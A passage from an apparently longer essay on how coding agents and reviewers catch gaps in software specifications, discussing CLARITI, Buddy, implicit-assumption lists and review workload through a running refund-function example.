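| CLARITI trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the coder had the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

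CLARITI beat GPT-5 by three tasks, which could be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of either model's questions could be answered from the complete report. Without the reward for answerability, the questions hardly helped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering what the coding agent has to read.

### What has CLARITI learned?

CLARITI may have learned to predict what would go wrong if a fact were missing, or it may have learned only what people tend to leave out of bug reports. The second would be enough for it to ask useful questions.

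The training favours the second explanation. Nothing in it required CLARITI to predict what a program would do, and a question about the error earned the same relevance score whatever the error was. The researchers had measured what matters to a coding agent, and CLARITI learned the result through the weights. When one test report complained of unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. These are sensible questions, but they would suit almost any complaint about how something looks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also concede that CLARITI finds surface gaps in a report but is less reliable than GPT-5 when noticing the gap requires a deep understanding of the code.

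CLARITI's training and test reports came from different projects, so it hadn't just memorised the projects. But all the reports were about open-source software, where an error message is nearly always worth having. Tickets from an unfamiliar domain would be a harder test. The refund ticket describes a new function, so there is no error message to request. If CLARITI still generated a question about which software version the shop uses and none about the lost reply, that would suggest a pattern learned from bug reports.

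It might also fail because it lacked knowledge of payments, so a fair test has to supply the facts. The test could use a laboratory machine with two invented commands, "flush" and "prime", and a ticket that says to repeat any command that gets no response. In one version of the manual, a second flush is harmless but a second prime wastes an expensive chemical. The other version reverses the effects. A model that works out consequences will ask about repeating whichever command wastes the chemical, so its question will change with the manual, whereas a model that has learned what tickets omit will probably ask the same questions both times.

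The kind of model the shop has makes little difference on routine tickets, since both kinds will catch omissions that resemble earlier ones. It does matter for something like the accounting program, which no earlier ticket mentioned.

### Simulated users

Buddy, an assistant that helps people write specifications, takes the opposite approach and builds a detailed model of the user. Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, designed it for vague requests, such as one for a personal website:

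1. Buddy drafts a specification and lists the choices that the request leaves to the user's taste, with four options for each. The website could be public, public with hidden contact details, protected by a password, or open by invitation only.
2. From the user's earlier conversations with coding agents, it builds a profile of the user and a summary of how the user tends to behave.
3. Three simulated users make each choice. All of them have the summary, but one has the whole profile, another lacks a random fifth of it, and the third has none of it.
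4. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it. It puts the remaining choices to the real user, starting with the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

This rule is cautious because Buddy decides alone only if the simulated users still agree when some or all of the profile is missing.

Wang and colleagues tested Buddy on SpecBench, a set of 50 software projects with clients simulated by language models. Language models also graded the finished specifications from 1 to 5. Buddy averaged 4.28 and Claude Code, running the same model, averaged 4.24. The difference in quality is negligible, but Buddy asked fewer questions. Real clients may be harder to predict than simulated ones.

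On the refund ticket, a simulated clerk might well object to a failed refund that leaves no written record. The double refund would be harder to catch, because all three simulated users could accept the retry for the same reason that ten programs did. The second approval would never come up, because Buddy raises no choices about capabilities that the request doesn't mention, a rule meant to stop projects from growing.

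Buddy also has the feature that a narrow coder was meant to avoid, a model of the user that guides what it does next. A company that adopts such a reviewer moves the safety problem to a different component, where it may be easier to contain. A reviewer doesn't need permission to change or release code. The company can also limit it to one batch of questions, as with CLARITI, so that it can't adjust its wording to the user's last reply. Buddy has more freedom, since it picks each question in turn and makes some choices for the user.

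### Gaps that appear during coding

CLARITI and Buddy finish their work before any code exists. In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) gave two reasons why nobody can complete a specification that early.

A specification may change while the program is being built for two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change. A stack is a store from which a program always takes the most recent item first. If the programmer builds it as an array, a block of memory with a set size, the stack may acquire a maximum depth that the specification never mentioned. Second, a way of building something can suggest additions. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may use an existing routine that also accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, and the specification may then grow to include them.

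The refund function can still fail in the same way after a good review. Suppose the reviewer has asked about lost replies, and the ticket now requires the retry to use the same idempotency key as the first request. The coder keeps the key in memory. If the program restarts between the two requests, it loses the key, creates a new one and pays the customer twice. Storing the key in the database would prevent this. A reviewer who read only the ticket had no particular reason to ask about restarts, because the gap didn't exist until the coder decided where to keep the key.

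There is some evidence that such gaps are common. Berry and Wing (1984) compared two successful methods, writing a specification before the program and writing a prototype before it, and suggested that both may work because the final program is the second time people think carefully about the problem. In Edwards and Schuster's experiment, according to the blog post, the pair of agents asked 43% of its questions in the middle of the work. An ordinary agent allowed to ask questions asked nearly all of them at the start and presumably missed whatever turned up later.

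Letting the reviewer read the existing code helps only partly. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for developing operating systems, a specification agent studies the relevant code before it questions the developer. The agent can discover that a request conflicts with that code, but it can't inspect code that nobody has written.

### Reporting every choice

To fix this, the coder can report every choice that the ticket didn't settle, so that a reviewer can decide which ones matter. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) recommends listing these choices in the description of every change that an agent proposes, since otherwise the agent picks a default and the reviewer sees only code. The coder only has to compare what it wrote with what the ticket required, without estimating a loss or thinking about clerks.

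Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines what belongs on the list. An implicit assumption is a statement that meets three conditions:

- The request doesn't contain it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- A different choice would also satisfy the request, but would make the program behave differently for some input.

Even very short programs contain several choices that the request left open. Asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote a seven-line solution that returned the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers, stopped at the first pair, and returned an empty list if there was no pair. It also used extra memory to save time.

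For the refund function, the coder's list might look like this:

| Gap | Line in the coder's list | Who would see the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the price | "Larger amounts go to the gateway unchanged" | The ticket's author |
| Euros or cents | "`amount` is in euros" | Whoever maintains the customer service software |
| Receipt or error | "A failed refund raises an error and gives no receipt" | Customer service |
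| Double refund | "The retry is a new request without a key", if the coder thinks of keys | Whoever looks after the gateway |
| Second approval | None | Nobody |
| Accounting program | "The receipt says 'We have refunded 40.00 euros'" | The accounts department |

The last line addresses a gap that nearly every other substitute failed to close. The coder doesn't need to suspect that anything reads the receipt, as long as it reports the receipt's wording and somebody in accounts sees the report. If only the ticket's author sees the report, the refunds will still be missing from the books.

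The second approval doesn't appear because Wu's third condition is in effect the two-programs test, which also missed this gap. Somebody who knows the company's rules has to compare them with the ticket itself, and can do that before coding starts. The shop therefore needs to review the ticket as well as the list.

The list also arrives after the coder has built on the assumptions in it. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) notes that an agent running unattended can't ask when a question comes up, so it assumes an answer and continues. If the reviewer rejects an assumption, somebody has to change the code that depends on it. Wu's system regenerates only that code, though it still has trouble when one change requires others elsewhere.

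### How much would the reviewer have to read?

Fang and colleagues' plugin for Claude Code produces lists of this kind, and its results give a rough estimate of their length. They ran it on 40 small tasks, each a change to a single function. The plugin combined the decisions that the coding agent reported with those that a second model found in a separate review. It listed 262 decisions, or 6.6 per task, even though the researchers had classed half of the requests as complete. Zhou and colleagues counted 4.5 implicit points per request, and Wu counted 3.8 assumptions per task, which are figures of the same order.

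If a reviewer needs half a minute for each line, 40 such tasks take a little over two hours. A team that finishes 40 small changes a week can manage that, but one whose agents finish 40 an hour can't. *The End of Code Review* (2026) predicts that human review will become the bottleneck wherever agents write the code, and argues that agents should take over the reviewing too. Programmers may also lose patience. Of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in only at important milestones. A list at the end of each task suits them better than questions throughout, but 13 of the 21 also worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

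The plugin shortens the work by ranking decisions, for instance by how much they affect and how easy they are to reverse. This brings back an old difficulty. The wording of a receipt affects little and is easy to change, so it would probably rank near the bottom. Sending each line to the department it concerns might work better, though somebody would have to realise that receipts concern the accounts department.

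A machine could read every line at little cost. In one demonstration, writing the code cost 47 cents and generating the plugin's report cost another 17. But a language model will detect the problem with the receipt only if it has information about the accounting program, so the company would have to write down which programs read what, along with rules such as the 500-euro limit.

### Choices that the coder doesn't see

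A reviewer can judge only the choices that reach the list. Of the 262 decisions in the plugin's results, 89 came only from the coding agent's own report, 116 only from the second model, and 57 from both. The agents only had to explain their changes briefly, so they would have reported more decisions if asked for a full list. But Wu asked models specifically for assumptions, and the best combination of open models still reached an F1 of only 0.66 when each entry had to name the same decision as one on the reference list.

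The overlap between the two lists can be used to estimate how many decisions neither source reported, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The coding agent reported 146 decisions, and the second model found 57 of them, or 39%. If the second model also found 39% of all decisions, its total of 173 implies about 440, of which some 180 appear on neither list. This estimate is very rough. Two language models probably miss the same things, which would make the true number higher, but the plugin matched entries by their wording and may have counted some decisions twice, which would make it lower.

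Some choices stay off the list because the coder was following instructions. The ticket requires a retry, so a coder who has never heard of idempotency keys sees nothing to report about how it sends the retry. Other choices leave no trace in the code because the coder never thought of the problem and so wrote nothing to prevent it. If two employees refund the same order at the same moment, both calls may check the amount left to refund before either has paid, and the customer gets the money twice.

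A coder can also inherit choices from someone else's code, as Swartout and Balzer's programmer did with wild cards. Suppose the coder uses a standard library to contact the gateway, and the library resends any request that gets no answer. The coder truthfully lists one retry after ten seconds, but the gateway may receive four requests. Someone would have to read the library's settings or watch the requests arrive to find out.
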